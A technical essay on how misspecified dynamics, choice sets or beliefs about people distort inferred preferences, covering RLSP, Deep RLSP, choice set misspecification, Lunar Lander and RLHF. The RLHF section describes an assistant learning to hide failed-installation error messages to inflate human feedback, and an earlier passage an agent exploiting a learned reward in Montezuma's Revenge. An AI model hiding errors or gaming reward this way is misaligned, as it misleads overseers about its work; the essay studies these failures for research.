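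However, Alice can wipe dust off a vase but cannot steer the train. The battery gridworld is closer to the dust case, because the train runs down by itself and Alice counteracts this. If the model includes the discharge, RLSP can detect her effort and correctly infers that she wants the train to run. If the model omits it, the modelled train would run with or without a new battery. Alice would appear to have used up a battery for nothing, and the only explanation would be that she wanted to get rid of it. A robot acting on this inference would put the last battery into the train as soon as it could, and the real train would stop sooner than necessary.

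### Odd signs with correct dynamics

RLSP inferred some dislike of batteries even when its model included the discharge. Putting a battery into the train keeps it running but leaves one fewer battery, so Alice's behaviour shows only the difference between her weights for a running train and for batteries. Suppose her true weights are 2 for a running train and 0 for batteries. Weights of +1 and −1 have the same difference, so they explain her behaviour equally well. RLSP's Gaussian prior favours small weights, so it gives +1 and −1, whose squares sum to 2, a higher probability than the true weights, whose squares sum to 4.

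The weight on apples on trees is negative for the same reason, since every apple that Alice puts in the basket first comes off a tree. The wrong sign did no harm in either gridworld. The robot uses up a battery by putting it into the train, and takes an apple off a tree by picking it, so in each case it earns the reward from both weights with one useful action.

The wrong sign matters once the robot can change one feature without the other. In a house with a rubbish bin, a robot with the weights +1 and −1 would gain reward by throwing away every spare battery and lose reward by buying new ones. Similarly, a robot with a negative weight on apples on trees could shake them to the ground and leave them to rot. More states of the same kind would not correct these weights. The learner would need to see Alice in a situation where one feature changes without the other, for example when she buys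 batteries before she needs them.

Uncertainty about Alice's starting point removed some odd weights and added another. In a second round of tests, Shah and colleagues had RLSP assume only that she was equally likely to have started in any state. The weight on carpets fell to nearly zero, because the possible pasts now included many routes that avoid them. The far-away vase also stayed intact, since Alice might have started at the purple door, and the shortest route from there to her goal runs over the vase. In the battery gridworld, however, RLSP inferred a very small positive weight on the train losing its charge. In some of the possible pasts, the train started with almost no charge and Alice let it stop although she had a battery. The robot still delivered the battery in time.

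### The wrong planning horizon

Shah and colleagues also varied how many steps RLSP assumed Alice had acted for. They kept the robot's own horizon fixed and measured how much true reward the robot collected.

Performance fell when the assumed horizon was too short. When it was too long, RLSP still learned what to leave alone, because a vase that stays intact for longer is even better evidence that Alice was careful. But it did worse at learning tasks such as picking apples, because Alice seemed to have done little in so much time. In the battery gridworld, with a horizon of 100 steps, the only explanation was that Alice waited until the 98th step to insert the battery, which hardly any reward function would lead her to do.

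They concluded that performance "degrades gracefully". At worst, the robot did about as well as if it had followed only the instruction. They warned that this might not hold outside gridworlds, because people make long plans in stages and a learner may see only part of a plan.

In this test, a wrong horizon changes how many steps RLSP simulates, but each step still follows the correct dynamics, in which trains lose charge and broken vases don't mend themselves. When the evidence becomes weak or contradictory, the inferred weights shrink towards zero and the robot mostly follows its instruction. The test does not cover a model that lacks a causal process. Such a model can produce a large weight with the wrong sign, and a robot that adds this weight to its instruction can do worse than one with the instruction alone. For example, a robot sent to fetch a book might stop to spread dust on Alice's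 clean vases.

The gridworld results also do not guarantee that a wrong horizon is harmless when a slow process is at work. Suppose again that three of Alice's ten vases are dusty, and that the learner knows a neglected vase has a 1 per cent chance of becoming dusty at each step. Alice has lived there for 100 steps, and keeping a vase clean for the whole period takes an effort of 2. With the right horizon, the learner infers a weight on dust of −3.32. With a horizon of 40 steps, it expects only a third of neglected vases to be dusty, so it concludes that Alice neglected about 91 per cent of her vases. That is more than the 88 per cent expected of someone who does not care about dust, so the inferred weight becomes positive, at +0.81. With a horizon of 300 steps, the weight is −2.92, so a learner that overestimates the horizon again infers correctly that Alice wants to avoid dust.

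A short horizon is less of a problem in ordinary IRL, which observes the actions. Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2023), in *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found that assuming a shorter horizon than the true one often gives better results faster. A short horizon limits how complex the inferred behaviour can be, so the learner is less likely to overfit a small set of demonstrations. This finding does not carry over to RLSP, where the horizon also determines how much could have happened before the robot arrived. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) compares several experts who share a reward function but plan different distances ahead, which in many applications identifies both the reward function and the horizons. RLSP cannot make this comparison because it has only one state, left by one person.

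### The moving boxes

RLSP also assumes that Alice's plans end when the robot arrives. Rohin Shah illustrates the problem with a robot deployed the day before Alice moves house. Her living room is full of moving boxes, and the robot may infer that she wants a lot of boxes there. She only needs them for the move, which RLSP does not take into account because it happens after the robot arrives.

Suppose that packing a box takes an effort of 2, that having it in the living room is worth −1 to Alice, and that having it ready for the move is worth 5. Packing a box then has a net value of 5 − 1 − 2 = 2, and by the Boltzmann formula with β = 1 she will have packed about 88 per cent of her boxes. If a learner's model assumes that her plans end tonight, the weight θ on boxes in the living room must account for the same odds. Solving θ − 2 = 2 gives θ = +4, when the true value is −1.

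Shah says there was no good reason for the assumption. He and his colleagues took it from maximum causal entropy IRL, where it makes more sense because the learner sees whole demonstrations. They noticed the mistake when the work was nearly done.

A longer horizon does not correct the sign by itself. If the learner's model does not include the move, the boxes stay where they are. If Alice plans 100 days ahead, the learner must then conclude that she values each box at 0.04 a day, which is still positive. If the model includes the move and a feature for being ready for it, the observed state determines only that the weights on readiness and on boxes in the living room add up to 4. A prior that pulls both weights towards zero divides the sum equally, so boxes in the living room get +2. The battery example has the same problem. To find the right sign, the learner would also need to see the living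 room in an ordinary week, when Alice has packed nothing.

How much harm comes from taking a means for an end? Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, study learned rewards of the form

r̂ = (1 − β) r + β V,

where r is the true reward of a state and V is its value, which includes the rewards a person expects to follow from it. This β is the degree of confusion between the two and has nothing to do with the β in the Boltzmann formula. They prove that in a three-state cycle, where the way to the goal passes through an unpleasant state, any fixed degree of confusion, however small, leads to the worst possible policy once the goal is valuable enough and takes long enough to reach again. With a goal worth 20 and a wait of about 100 steps, a β of about 0.06 is enough.

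They name two conditions that make an environment vulnerable. High-reward states must be hard to revisit often, and there must be unpleasant but promising states where it is easy to stay. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, for example, an agent trained on a learned reward stayed at the top of a ladder that leads towards a key, because finishing the level would have ended its supply of reward.

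The moving boxes meet only the second condition. A room full of boxes is unpleasant and easy to maintain, but Alice can enjoy her new home for years. A learner that only slightly confused reward with value would therefore still help her move. The learner in Shah's example makes a larger mistake, because it attributes all the reward to the boxes and learns nothing about the new home.

### Preferences that nobody's actions produced

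Shah and colleagues point out that the world can satisfy a preference without anyone having worked for it. People want the air to contain oxygen, for example, but it would contain oxygen whatever they wanted, so RLSP infers no preference for it, just as it learned nothing from the far-away vase. The researchers consider this a minor problem for household robots but a potentially important one for more capable systems.

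Shah adds that RLSP might infer that people want more carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. It can make this mistake even with correct dynamics, because people did raise carbon dioxide levels while heating their homes and driving to work. As with the batteries, a learner that sees two things change together may infer that people want both.

Conversely, people may want something they have not managed to bring about. Lindner and colleagues mention Bob, whose room is messy because he is too busy to clean it. The mess reveals little about how clean he would like the room to be. A learner that overestimates his free time will infer that he doesn't mind the mess.

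### Deep RLSP

The gridworlds are small enough for RLSP to account for every possible past, and people chose the features by hand. Deep RLSP removes both limits. It samples pasts by combining its backward model with a second network, which predicts Alice's last action.

A third network learns the features by encoding each state as 30 numbers from which it can reconstruct the state. Lindner and colleagues train this network separately, on random movements. If the program learned its features from the single observed state, it could give that state a reward of 1 and every other state 0, which would explain the observation but teach the robot nothing.

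Training starts with pasts of one step and lengthens them to ten. The backward networks learn from many kinds of movement rather than from a known starting state, so it no longer matters much whether the horizon matches the time that passed. However, the program cannot use information about the starting state. Lindner and colleagues give the example of Alice leaving San Francisco airport, where the likely flight depends on whether she began in New York or Tokyo.

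They tested Deep RLSP on bodies in the physics simulator MuJoCo. For each task, they trained a policy on the true reward, took 1, 10 or 50 states from its runs and gave Deep RLSP only those states. They compared it with the method that rewards resemblance to the observed features, and with GAIL, an imitation method that also saw the actions. The table gives average returns over three runs for 1, 10 and 50 states, in that order.

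| Task | Trained on true reward | Deep RLSP | Resemblance to observed features | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole | 1,000 | 303 / 335 / 339 | 6 / 3 / 6 | 1,000 / 1,000 / 1,000 |
| Cheetah, forwards | 13,236 | 4,591 / 6,917 / 6,078 | 6,466 / 6,245 / 4,504 | −288 / −296 / −54 |
| Cheetah, backwards | 13,361 | 5,730 / 7,917 / 7,588 | 12,443 / 12,829 / 11,616 | −335 / −283 / 2,113 |
| Hopper, a fall ends the run | 3,274 | 68 / 47 / 72 | 99 / 159 / 65 | 991 / 813 / 501 |
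| Hopper, a fall costs reward | 3,363 | 1,850 / 2,998 / 1,667 | 2,537 / 3,103 / 2,078 | 990 / 784 / 508 |

Scores varied widely between runs. The average score of 303 on the pole has a standard error of 299, which is what one run of about 900 and two runs near 4 would give. The hopper, a one-legged robot, hopped but often fell over, so its score depended heavily on how the test treated falls.

Deep RLSP did best on skills for which nobody had written a reward. It learned to balance a cheetah on its front leg fairly well from one state showing the pose, though the cheetah sometimes fell. It needed 50 states to learn a jumping skill. Rewarding similarity to the observed features produced nothing like either skill.

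In the gridworlds, Deep RLSP behaved just as RLSP had with the same hand-made features. The resemblance method failed in the vase room because it takes its weights from the observed feature values. The feature counted broken vases, and the count was zero, so broken vases got no weight. Lindner and colleagues expect that the method would have succeeded with a count of unbroken vases. In the battery gridworld, the resemblance method inferred that nobody should use up a battery, the opposite of what RLSP had inferred from the same state.

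We can learn little about wrong dynamics from these experiments, because they used the simulator itself as the forward model. Lindner and colleagues also tried learning the forward dynamics, but the resulting reward and policy worked only in the learned model, not in the actual environment. They report this as a failed attempt, without distinguishing a misleading reward from a policy that exploited the model's errors. The signs of the weights would also be hard to check, because the 30 learned features have no obvious meaning. Lindner and colleagues point out that the "human" and the "robot" in these tests were the same simulated body. The tests also included no process like dust that a person might have resisted or ignored.

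### Real people's shelves and fridges

*EgoAsk* (2026) describes recent work on household robots that infers people's preferences from how they arrange their belongings, using the current scene, earlier scenes or both. In *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context* (2025), Ramachandruni and Chernova asked 72 online workers to arrange objects in pictured fridges, pantries and other furniture. They removed some objects from each arrangement and tested whether programs could return them to the places that person had chosen. In familiar environments, a program given only the current scene placed 37 per cent of the objects correctly. The best program, which also used the person's earlier arrangements, placed 59 per cent correctly. It also used the language model GPT-4, so the earlier arrangements may not account for all of the improvement.

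These programs represent a scene as a list of objects and the surfaces they stand on, and don't model how each object got there. Ramachandruni and Chernova report that a coffee mug left at random in a fridge can mislead their best program. The workers had also placed every object on purpose, whereas in a lived-in kitchen, mugs collect by the sink because nobody has washed them yet. A program without dynamics may infer that they belong there.

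*Abstention-Aware Personalized Object Rearrangement via Uncertainty-Guided LLM Assistance* (Collin and Ayub, 2026) notes that earlier methods typically assume the observed scene is correctly arranged. Its benchmark includes deliberately misplaced objects, which existing programs handled poorly. A language model generated the scenes, so the errors did not come from daily life. Observing more scenes will average out random mistakes, but not recurring ones like the mugs that pile up by the sink every day.

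Even when people put an object away carefully, they may choose its place for a practical reason. In *Explaining Why Things Go Where They Go*, Fashae, Burke and colleagues (2025) had 63 people arrange virtual kitchens and living rooms and rate their reasons. The ratings supported four distinct reasons: fit with the space, easy reach, keeping related things together and putting things where others would expect them. A person who keeps mugs beside the kettle for easy reach may not care where they are once a robot makes the tea. A learner that has inferred only that the person prefers mugs beside the kettle will keep putting them there, even when the person would rather have the counter free.

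## The unnoticed peanuts and the lunar lander: when the person lacks a fact

A learner can also get a preference backwards when the person lacks a fact that the learner has. Suppose a shopper buys the more expensive of two packets of peanuts because its flashy packaging catches her eye. She never notices the other packet, which looks dull, costs less and contains more peanuts. A robot that assumes she saw both will infer that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts. The example comes from *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020), which examines what happens when a learner is wrong about the options a person had.

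Let θ be the reward of the flashy packet minus that of the plain one, with β = 1. A shopper who saw both would buy the flashy one with probability σ(θ). A learner that assumes she saw both, and starts from a standard normal prior, estimates θ at +0.40 after one flashy purchase and +1.63 after ten. But a shopper who wants peanuts and sees only the flashy packet will buy it regardless of her taste in packaging. Her purchases give no information about that taste, so the estimate should stay at zero.

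She may notice the plain packet on only some trips. Suppose her true θ is −1, so that she buys the flashy packet 27 per cent of the time when she sees both. If she notices the plain one on fewer than about 68 per cent of her trips, she still buys the flashy packet most of the time, and the learner infers a positive θ. If she notices it on fewer than half, the learner infers a positive θ however much she dislikes the flashy packet.

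### Five kinds of wrong choice set

The choice set is the set of options from which the person could in fact choose. Choice set misspecification is a difference between that set, C_H, and the set C_R that the learner assumes. When the learner sees a choice *c*, it updates its beliefs about the weights θ by

P(θ | c, C_R) ∝ P(θ) × exp(β r_θ(c)) / Σ exp(β r_θ(c′)),

where the sum runs over every option c′ in C_R. The assumed options matter only through this sum. Each option that the learner adds is one more thing that the person appears to have turned down.

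If the person picks something outside C_R, the learner observes an event to which it assigned zero probability and can fall back on a safe policy. Freedman and colleagues therefore study cases in which the choice lies in both sets. They sort these cases by how the sets differ and by which of them contains the best option, meaning the one the person would like most from either set. The table also gives the average regret from their experiments.

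| Class | Best option | The learner's set, compared with the person's | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | in both sets | lacks some options | 0.04 |
| A2 | in both sets | has extra options | −0.04 |
| A3 | in both sets | lacks some and has extra ones | −0.001 |
| B2 | only in the learner's set | has extra options | 0.228 |
| B3 | only in the learner's set | lacks some and has extra ones | 2.059 |

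There is no B1, because a learner's set that only leaves out some of the person's options cannot contain one that the person lacks. The peanuts belong to B2, because the learner adds a packet that the shopper didn't notice but would have preferred.

The experiments used four gridworlds of 20 by 20 squares. Each route starts in the upper left corner and lasts at most 35 steps, and the goal is in the lower right. The reward depends on how much lava the route crosses, how many steps it takes, and whether it reaches the goal, which is worth 2. A simulated person picked the best route from their set of routes. The program then inferred the reward once with the person's real set and once with the wrong one, and planned a route for each result. Regret is the true reward of the route planned with the real set minus that of the route planned with the wrong set. It can be negative because the wrong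 set sometimes happens to bring the program's inference closer to the true reward.

Each class had 24 trials, and the median regret was zero in every class, so a wrong set often made no difference to the robot's route. The average for B3 comes from a few trials with very high regret, the worst at 24.7. In A1 the learner became more confident than it should have been, and in A2 it became less confident by the same amount.

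Freedman and colleagues proved that the expected regret is zero if the person chooses the same thing from either set and each pair of sets is as likely as the same pair swapped. Swapping the sets then turns the wrong inference into the right one and reverses the sign of the regret, so every harmful pair has a helpful counterpart. Swapping turns A1 into A2, so their averages cancel. It turns A3 into another case of A3, so under these conditions A3 has an expected regret of zero by itself.

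This result is little reassurance about real people, because their blind spots are not random. Shoppers overlook dull packets far more often than flashy ones. Freedman and colleagues acknowledge that random choice sets are unrealistic, and they built a fifth gridworld around a plausible human habit. People tend to take the word "goal" to mean the place where a route ends, so the simulated person considered only routes that end there. The learner assumed that the person had also considered a route that avoids the lava but never reaches the goal. When the person took a long route through lava, the learner concluded that they had rejected the lava-free one. This one extra option led to a regret of 0.666.

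### How the worst case arises

In the worst case, the person picks the best option from a bad set, and the learner compares that choice with a much better set. Suppose Alice knows two 30-step routes, one crossing 10 squares of lava and the other 12. Her true weights are −0.1 per step and −0.2 per square of lava, so she takes the route with 10.

The learner doesn't know about the route with 12 squares of lava. It believes that Alice could have taken 20 steps with 5 squares of lava, or 15 steps with 2. Among the options it considers, she chose the route that was longest and had the most lava. Under her true weights, the chance of this choice would be about 3 per cent. Under the exactly opposite weights, +0.1 and +0.2, it would be about 85 per cent. This one demonstration therefore favours the opposite of her preferences by 26 to 1.

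This happens only if the learner's set includes better routes that Alice did not have and lacks the worse route that she turned down. If the set included the route with 12 squares of lava, the learner would have some evidence that Alice dislikes lava, and the odds for the opposite weights would fall to 12 to 1. In a B2 example from the same experiments, this kind of evidence was enough to give lava's weight the right sign, although the learner still inferred that the person enjoyed taking longer.

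B2 normally guarantees such evidence, because the learner's set contains everything the person could choose, including what they rejected. The exception is when the person has only one option, like a shopper who sees a single packet. She has rejected nothing, so the peanuts can push the learner's estimate directly away from her tastes, even though they belong to the milder class.

Freedman and colleagues suggest that learners should err on the side of a large choice set, which makes B3 less likely. This should prevent some of the disasters, but a larger set will also contain more options the person never noticed.

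### Options and histories that the learner computes

A learner seldom has a list of a person's options, so it usually infers them from its model of the dynamics. When it sees only a final state, it uses the same model to infer the histories that could have led to that state. If the model leaves out a process, the learner can get either the options or the histories wrong.

Suppose a learner doesn't know that fruit rots. It finds an empty bowl in January and concludes that Alice could have kept the strawberries she bought in June. It therefore counts a full bowl among the options she turned down and infers that she doesn't care for strawberries. In the dusty vase case, the learner has the right list of possible final states but attaches the wrong histories to them.

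In their work on misspecified models in IRL, Steinhardt and Evans describe the general pattern for actions. If a learner wrongly believes that a person could have done something, it may conclude that the person greatly values not doing it. Correct dynamics remove the strawberries from the set of options but do not help with the peanuts, because the cheaper packet really was on the shelf. To exclude that packet, the learner has to know that the shopper hadn't noticed it.

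If the learner also has to estimate hidden states, as in Zolnouri and Cayci's analysis, wrong dynamics distort the features before the learner uses anyone's preferences.

### Landing a spacecraft with the wrong physics

A person may know every option and still be wrong about what each one does. Reddy and colleagues studied this with Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires a main engine and two side thrusters to land between two flags. People played as if gravity were weaker than it was, and often crashed. A learning algorithm built on the assumption that players understood the physics might infer that they didn't mind crashing.

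Ordinary IRL infers people's goals from their behavior, whereas Reddy and colleagues first infer their beliefs. They give players tasks whose goals the researchers have set, so that the only unknown is what the players believe about the controls. The method models the players the same way RLSP models Alice, except that it computes their Q values from the dynamics they believe in.

The program adjusts these believed dynamics to make the recorded actions as probable as possible. It trains a separate network to estimate Q for each task, and a penalty keeps these networks consistent with a single set of believed dynamics shared by all the tasks.

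Inferring what someone believes about the controls takes more than one task. Suppose someone presses the left key whenever a target is on the right of the screen. They may believe that the left key moves the cursor right, but their choices would also make sense if they believed it sent the cursor straight to this target. If the target moves and they press a different key, the second explanation fails. Another safeguard is to assume that the person expects only outcomes that some real action could produce. In simulations, this helped when a user had confused the keys in the same way everywhere, but had mixed effects when the confusion varied from place to place.

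Once the method has estimated the beliefs, a standard IRL program can use them to interpret behaviour on tasks with unknown goals. Reddy and colleagues tested this on a grid of 49 squares with a simulated user who mixed up the keys. IRL failed to learn the user's reward function when it used the real dynamics, but learned an accurate one when it used the estimated beliefs. In another simulation, a user ignored inertia and behaved as if the keys set speed directly, and the method recovered that belief.

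Twelve people took part in the Lunar Lander study. The landing site could be in any of nine places, which gave nine tasks with known goals. Each participant played 45 rounds without help and 45 with it, in an order that varied between participants. To help, the program inferred from each key press where the player expected the craft to go, then fired whichever thruster would best take it there under the real physics.

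The estimated beliefs corresponded to a slower game with weaker forces. With help, participants landed successfully more often and crashed less often (p < 0.0001 for both). They also took 84 actions a minute instead of 18, which let them steady the craft. Their average ratings, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), changed as follows.

| Statement | Without help | With help |
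|---|---|---|
| I landed between the flags | 1.92 | 4.00 |
| I didn't crash | 1.17 | 3.00 |
| My intended actions were carried out | 2.75 | 5.25 |
| I intuitively understood the physics of the game | 4.58 | 6.00 |

These results show that the estimated model was useful, but they are only indirect evidence that it matched what people believed. The help also cut the craft's average speed by 30 per cent, and a slower craft is easier for anyone to land. Some players may have understood gravity but reacted too slowly. Reddy and colleagues similarly suggest that people may know the real dynamics but plan with a simpler version because the full one is too demanding. The study also did not infer the players' reward functions, so the evidence that accounting for believed dynamics corrects an inferred reward comes from the simulated user.

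### Ratings under a false belief about a robot

Gong and Zhang estimate a person's reward function and beliefs together, from ratings of a robot's behaviour. Their program, GeReL, assumes that people rate a robot by how closely its actions match what they would expect. If the person would expect the robot's successive actions with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the predicted rating is the highest possible rating times (p₁ × … × pₙ)^(1/n). On a scale up to 5, two actions with probability 0.9 each give a predicted rating of 4.5. If one of them instead has probability 0.1, the predicted rating drops to 1.5.

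In one simulation, the rater believed that the robot's "up" and "down" commands were swapped. A rater who wants the robot to go up then gives low ratings to the "up" command, even though it moves the robot up. A learner that assumes the rater knows the controls infers that going up is bad. For two such learners, the distances between the inferred and true rewards were 26.7 and 23.3, compared with 12.2 for GeReL.

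The researchers then asked online participants to rate a robot that fetches coffee, sometimes in the rain. An umbrella keeps the robot dry but may make it spill the coffee. Twelve people rated a humanoid robot, and twelve others rated a robot on wheels doing the same things. The researchers had made the humanoid less likely to spill, but participants thought it was more likely to, rating the likelihood at 3.58 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.92 for the wheeled robot. Participants also cared more about the humanoid getting wet, at 3.67 compared with 2.83.

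GeReL inferred both differences correctly from the ratings alone. When Gong and Zhang fixed people's beliefs to match the real dynamics, the program inferred that people cared more about the wheeled robot getting wet. This inference from real people's feedback was inverted, but it concerns a difference between two groups of twelve, and the first difference in their answers was barely significant (p = 0.047).

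### The closed noodle shop

People make such allowances for ignorance every day. Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who walks to a café that has already closed. A learner that assumes the person knew it was closed will infer that they like walking, while most people would guess that they wanted a drink. Even a human observer would hesitate over someone who takes a drug that doesn't work. The person may believe it works, have picked up the wrong pill, or want the side effects, and each explanation implies a different preference.

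Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built a program that evaluates such explanations together by assigning probabilities to combinations of tastes, beliefs and planning habits. It updates these probabilities as someone walks through a small town to find lunch. In one case, the walker takes a long route past a closed noodle shop and ends up at a vegetarian café. This route suggests a liking for noodles if the walker thought the shop was open, but provides no evidence about noodles if the walker knew it was closed.

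What the learner infers depends heavily on what it assumes the walker believes. Suppose half of all walkers like noodles best, and half of each group think the shop is open. A walker who likes noodles best and thinks the shop is open takes this route with probability 0.9, and anyone else takes it with probability 0.1. After seeing the route, a learner that allows for both beliefs infers an 83 per cent chance that the walker likes noodles best. If the learner is certain that the walker knew the shop was closed, the chance stays at 50 per cent.

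Evans and colleagues compared their program with human observers. They asked 40 people to explain the walk past the noodle shop, and 31 others to explain why someone went to a distant doughnut shop when a branch of the same chain was nearer. Many suggested ignorance, and one wrote that the walker "did not know there was a closer location". For both walks, the program and the participants agreed on the three most plausible kinds of explanation. False beliefs and plain preferences ranked above giving in to temptation.

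This agreement shows that the program's inferences resemble people's, but it is a weaker test than recovering known preferences. The walkers were drawings on a grid, and the participants could only guess at their preferences. Evans and colleagues name alternatives to human judgement as a priority for further work.

### People who see only part of what an AI did

Developers train many AI systems by asking people which of two outputs or behaviours they prefer, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). These people often see only part of what the system did. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an assistant that installs software and can hide error messages. If the user sees no error, either the assistant left the computer alone or an installation failed and the assistant hid the message.

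Suppose a user values a failed installation at −5 and an untouched computer at 0. When the user sees no message, they estimate a 30 per cent chance of a hidden failure and score the result at −1.5. They score a visible failure at −5. Standard RLHF treats these scores as if they were based on what really happened, so it learns that a hidden failure is 3.5 better than a visible one, and the assistant learns to hide its errors.

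Lang and colleagues call the gap of 3.5 an overestimation error. They proved that when what happened fully determines what people see, a system that gets the best possible feedback from them but not the best possible true reward must show at least one of two faults. In deceptive inflation, it makes people overestimate its performance more often or by more. In overjustification, it gives up some true reward to stop people from underestimating it, for example by filling the screen with needlessly detailed logs.

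Would it help if the learner knew exactly what the user believed? It would then understand that −1.5 is an average over two possibilities:

0.7 × (value of an untouched computer) + 0.3 × (value of a hidden failure) = −1.5

Values of 0 and −5 satisfy this equation, but so do −3 and +2, which would make a hidden failure good. Lang and colleagues show that this kind of ambiguity can remain after any amount of feedback, and can be large enough to allow arbitrarily bad policies. It disappears in other cases, such as when the learner may assume that a failure is equally bad whether or not its message appears. The visible failure then gives −5, and the equation gives 0 for the untouched computer. In small experiments, modelling what people could see improved the results.

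*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) builds on this by describing beliefs through features. An evaluator looks at some behaviour, forms an impression of how strongly each feature is present, and gives a score equal to the weighted sum of those impressions. A learner that knows the impressions can attribute the score to what the evaluator thought had happened.

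One of their examples concerns computer code that an evaluator scores on four features, with true weights of −10 for security flaws, −2 for syntax errors, +1 for simplicity and +3 for validity. The evaluator misses the security flaw in a valid piece of code and gives it a 3. A learner that has data on the flaw, and treats the evaluator as having seen it, infers that flaws don't matter, because the code got the full score for validity. If the learner instead models what the evaluator believed about the code, this score gives it no information about the weight on flaws. If the evaluator misses the flaws in every example, a positive weight on them fits the feedback as well as a negative one.

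Adding a piece of code whose flaw the evaluator does notice resolves the ambiguity in this example. The evaluator gives it −7, from which a learner that models the evaluator's beliefs can work out the correct weight of −10. A learner without such a model now has scores of 3 and −7 for code with identical features. If it fits its weights by least squares, it gets −5, half the true value. More generally, Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears if the evaluator's impressions, taken together, cover every combination of features that can occur. People can therefore misjudge some examples without spoiling the inference, provided the learner knows how they misjudged them.

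Nobody has a complete list of the features people think in. Lang and Forré show that a broader model can replace the true one if it can reproduce every combination of preferences and feedback that the true one allows and leaves no ambiguity of its own. They suggest building such a model from the internal features of large AI models, but their work is theoretical and they have not tested the idea.

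### Where modelling beliefs fails

A learner can also get the sign of a preference wrong by overestimating a person's ignorance. Suppose a shopper always sees both packets and buys the flashy one six times in ten because she slightly prefers it. Her true θ is +0.41. A learner that assumes she overlooks the plain packet on half of her trips expects at least five flashy purchases in ten, whatever her preference. It attributes five of the six to oversight, which leaves only one flashy purchase in the five trips on which it assumes she saw both packets. It therefore infers that θ is −1.39.

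Choosing the model that best predicts behaviour does not reliably prevent this. Steinhardt and Evans point out that a large change in the values a model assigns to a person may hardly change its predictions. If someone does a boring task for 99 days to reach a goal on the hundredth, a model in which they enjoy boring tasks is right 99 per cent of the time. A model that includes the goal but has small errors elsewhere can easily do worse. Inferring beliefs and rewards together is harder still. In the simulation with the mixed-up keys, a program that did so performed much worse than the two-stage method of Reddy and colleagues.

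Some kinds of ignorance also don't fit the usual models, in which people start with beliefs and update them sensibly. Steinhardt and Evans mention someone who keeps forgetting and resetting their passwords. People forget some strings of characters and remember others, and a learner without a model of forgetting may infer that the person likes resetting passwords. Reddy and colleagues assume that beliefs stay fixed, and in their continuous tasks they represent those beliefs with at most seven parameters. Assuming fixed beliefs may suit a player who has practised a game for a while, but many people are still learning how things work and what they like.

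In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) consider a person who is still learning, such as someone who tries many kinds of film before settling on thrillers. They assume that the person's average loss per choice, compared with always making the best choice, shrinks towards zero. A program can then find good choices by copying the person's latest one. The upper limit on the program's total loss is only slightly higher than the limit on the person's.

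However, they also prove that no program can be guaranteed to learn how much the person likes each option. Once someone chooses only thrillers, their choices don't show whether they like comedies almost as much or can't stand them. The program can infer the rewards if the person keeps choosing by the Boltzmann formula while their estimates approach the truth. Such a person still picks a comedy now and then, so the program can learn from how often they choose each option, and their early mistakes matter less and less.

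Both guarantees require the person to discover what they were missing. A film viewer who watches a new genre finds out whether they like it, but a shopper who never looks at the plain packet learns nothing about it by eating peanuts from the other one.

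## A three-state world: how small an error in the dynamics can mislead

Most of the learner's errors so far have been large, such as a missing process, an unnoticed packet, or a choice of routes that didn't exist. But a learner can also model every process and get one probability slightly wrong. An appendix to Skalse and Abate's 2024 paper on sensitivity gives a small example of the possible consequences. A person in state s₀ can take an action that leads to s₁ with some probability and otherwise to s₂, and the learner has that probability wrong.

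Skalse and Abate use letters for the quantities, but numbers are easier to follow. Suppose s₀ is a harbour, s₁ a calm sea and s₂ a storm. Alice can stay in the harbour, which is worth 0 to her, or take her boat out. The sea is calm on 60 per cent of days, but the learner believes the figure is 50 per cent.

If a calm trip is worth +50 to Alice and a stormy one −50, going out is worth 0.6 × 50 − 0.4 × 50 = 10 to her. Under the learner's odds, it would be worth 0. It would also be worth 0 to someone who doesn't care about the weather and to someone who values storms at +50 and calm at −50, so the learner expects all three people to behave alike. In reality, Alice prefers to sail, the second person has no preference, and the storm lover prefers to stay ashore because a trip is worth −10 to them.

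Suppose the learner watches Alice sail on 73 per cent of days. With β = 0.1, it correctly infers that a trip is worth 10 to her on average. If calm and stormy trips are equally likely, their values must add up to 20, but many pairs of values do.

| Inferred value of calm | Inferred value of storm | Trip at the learner's odds | Trip at the real odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| +50 | −30 | 10 | 18 |
| +10 | +10 | 10 | 10 |
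| −40 | +60 | 10 | 0 |
| −90 | +110 | 10 | −10 |

All four rows fit Alice's behaviour perfectly, but her real values, +50 and −50, do not. Skalse and Abate show that the last column can take any value. A robot with the rewards in the bottom row will still take Alice out as long as it keeps the wrong odds, because its two mistakes cancel. If it later learns how often the sea is calm but keeps the rewards it inferred, it will leave the boat in the harbour. So a robot that improves its model must also infer again what people want.

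A smaller error can also reverse Alice's preference, but only if the rewards are more extreme. If the sea is really calm on 51 per cent of days, and her behaviour again shows that a trip is worth 10, the rewards needed are −990 and +1,010. At 50.1 per cent, they are −9,990 and +10,010.

### Changes to a reward function that make no difference

Moving value from calm to storm is an example of S′-redistribution, named after the symbol for the next state. It applies to rewards R(s, a, s′) that can depend on the outcome of an action as well as on the action itself. It changes the rewards of the possible outcomes but leaves each action's average reward as it was:

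Σ T(s′ | s, a) R₂(s, a, s′) = Σ T(s′ | s, a) R₁(s, a, s′).

If calm and storm are equally likely, a learner can add 10 to the reward for calm and subtract 10 from the reward for storm without changing the average reward. If calm has probability 0.6 and storm 0.4, it would have to subtract 15 from the reward for storm. S′-redistribution also allows any reward for an outcome with probability zero. In a model that leaves out settling dust, a clean vase never becomes dusty by itself. If that event can have its own reward, no amount of behaviour can limit what it is.

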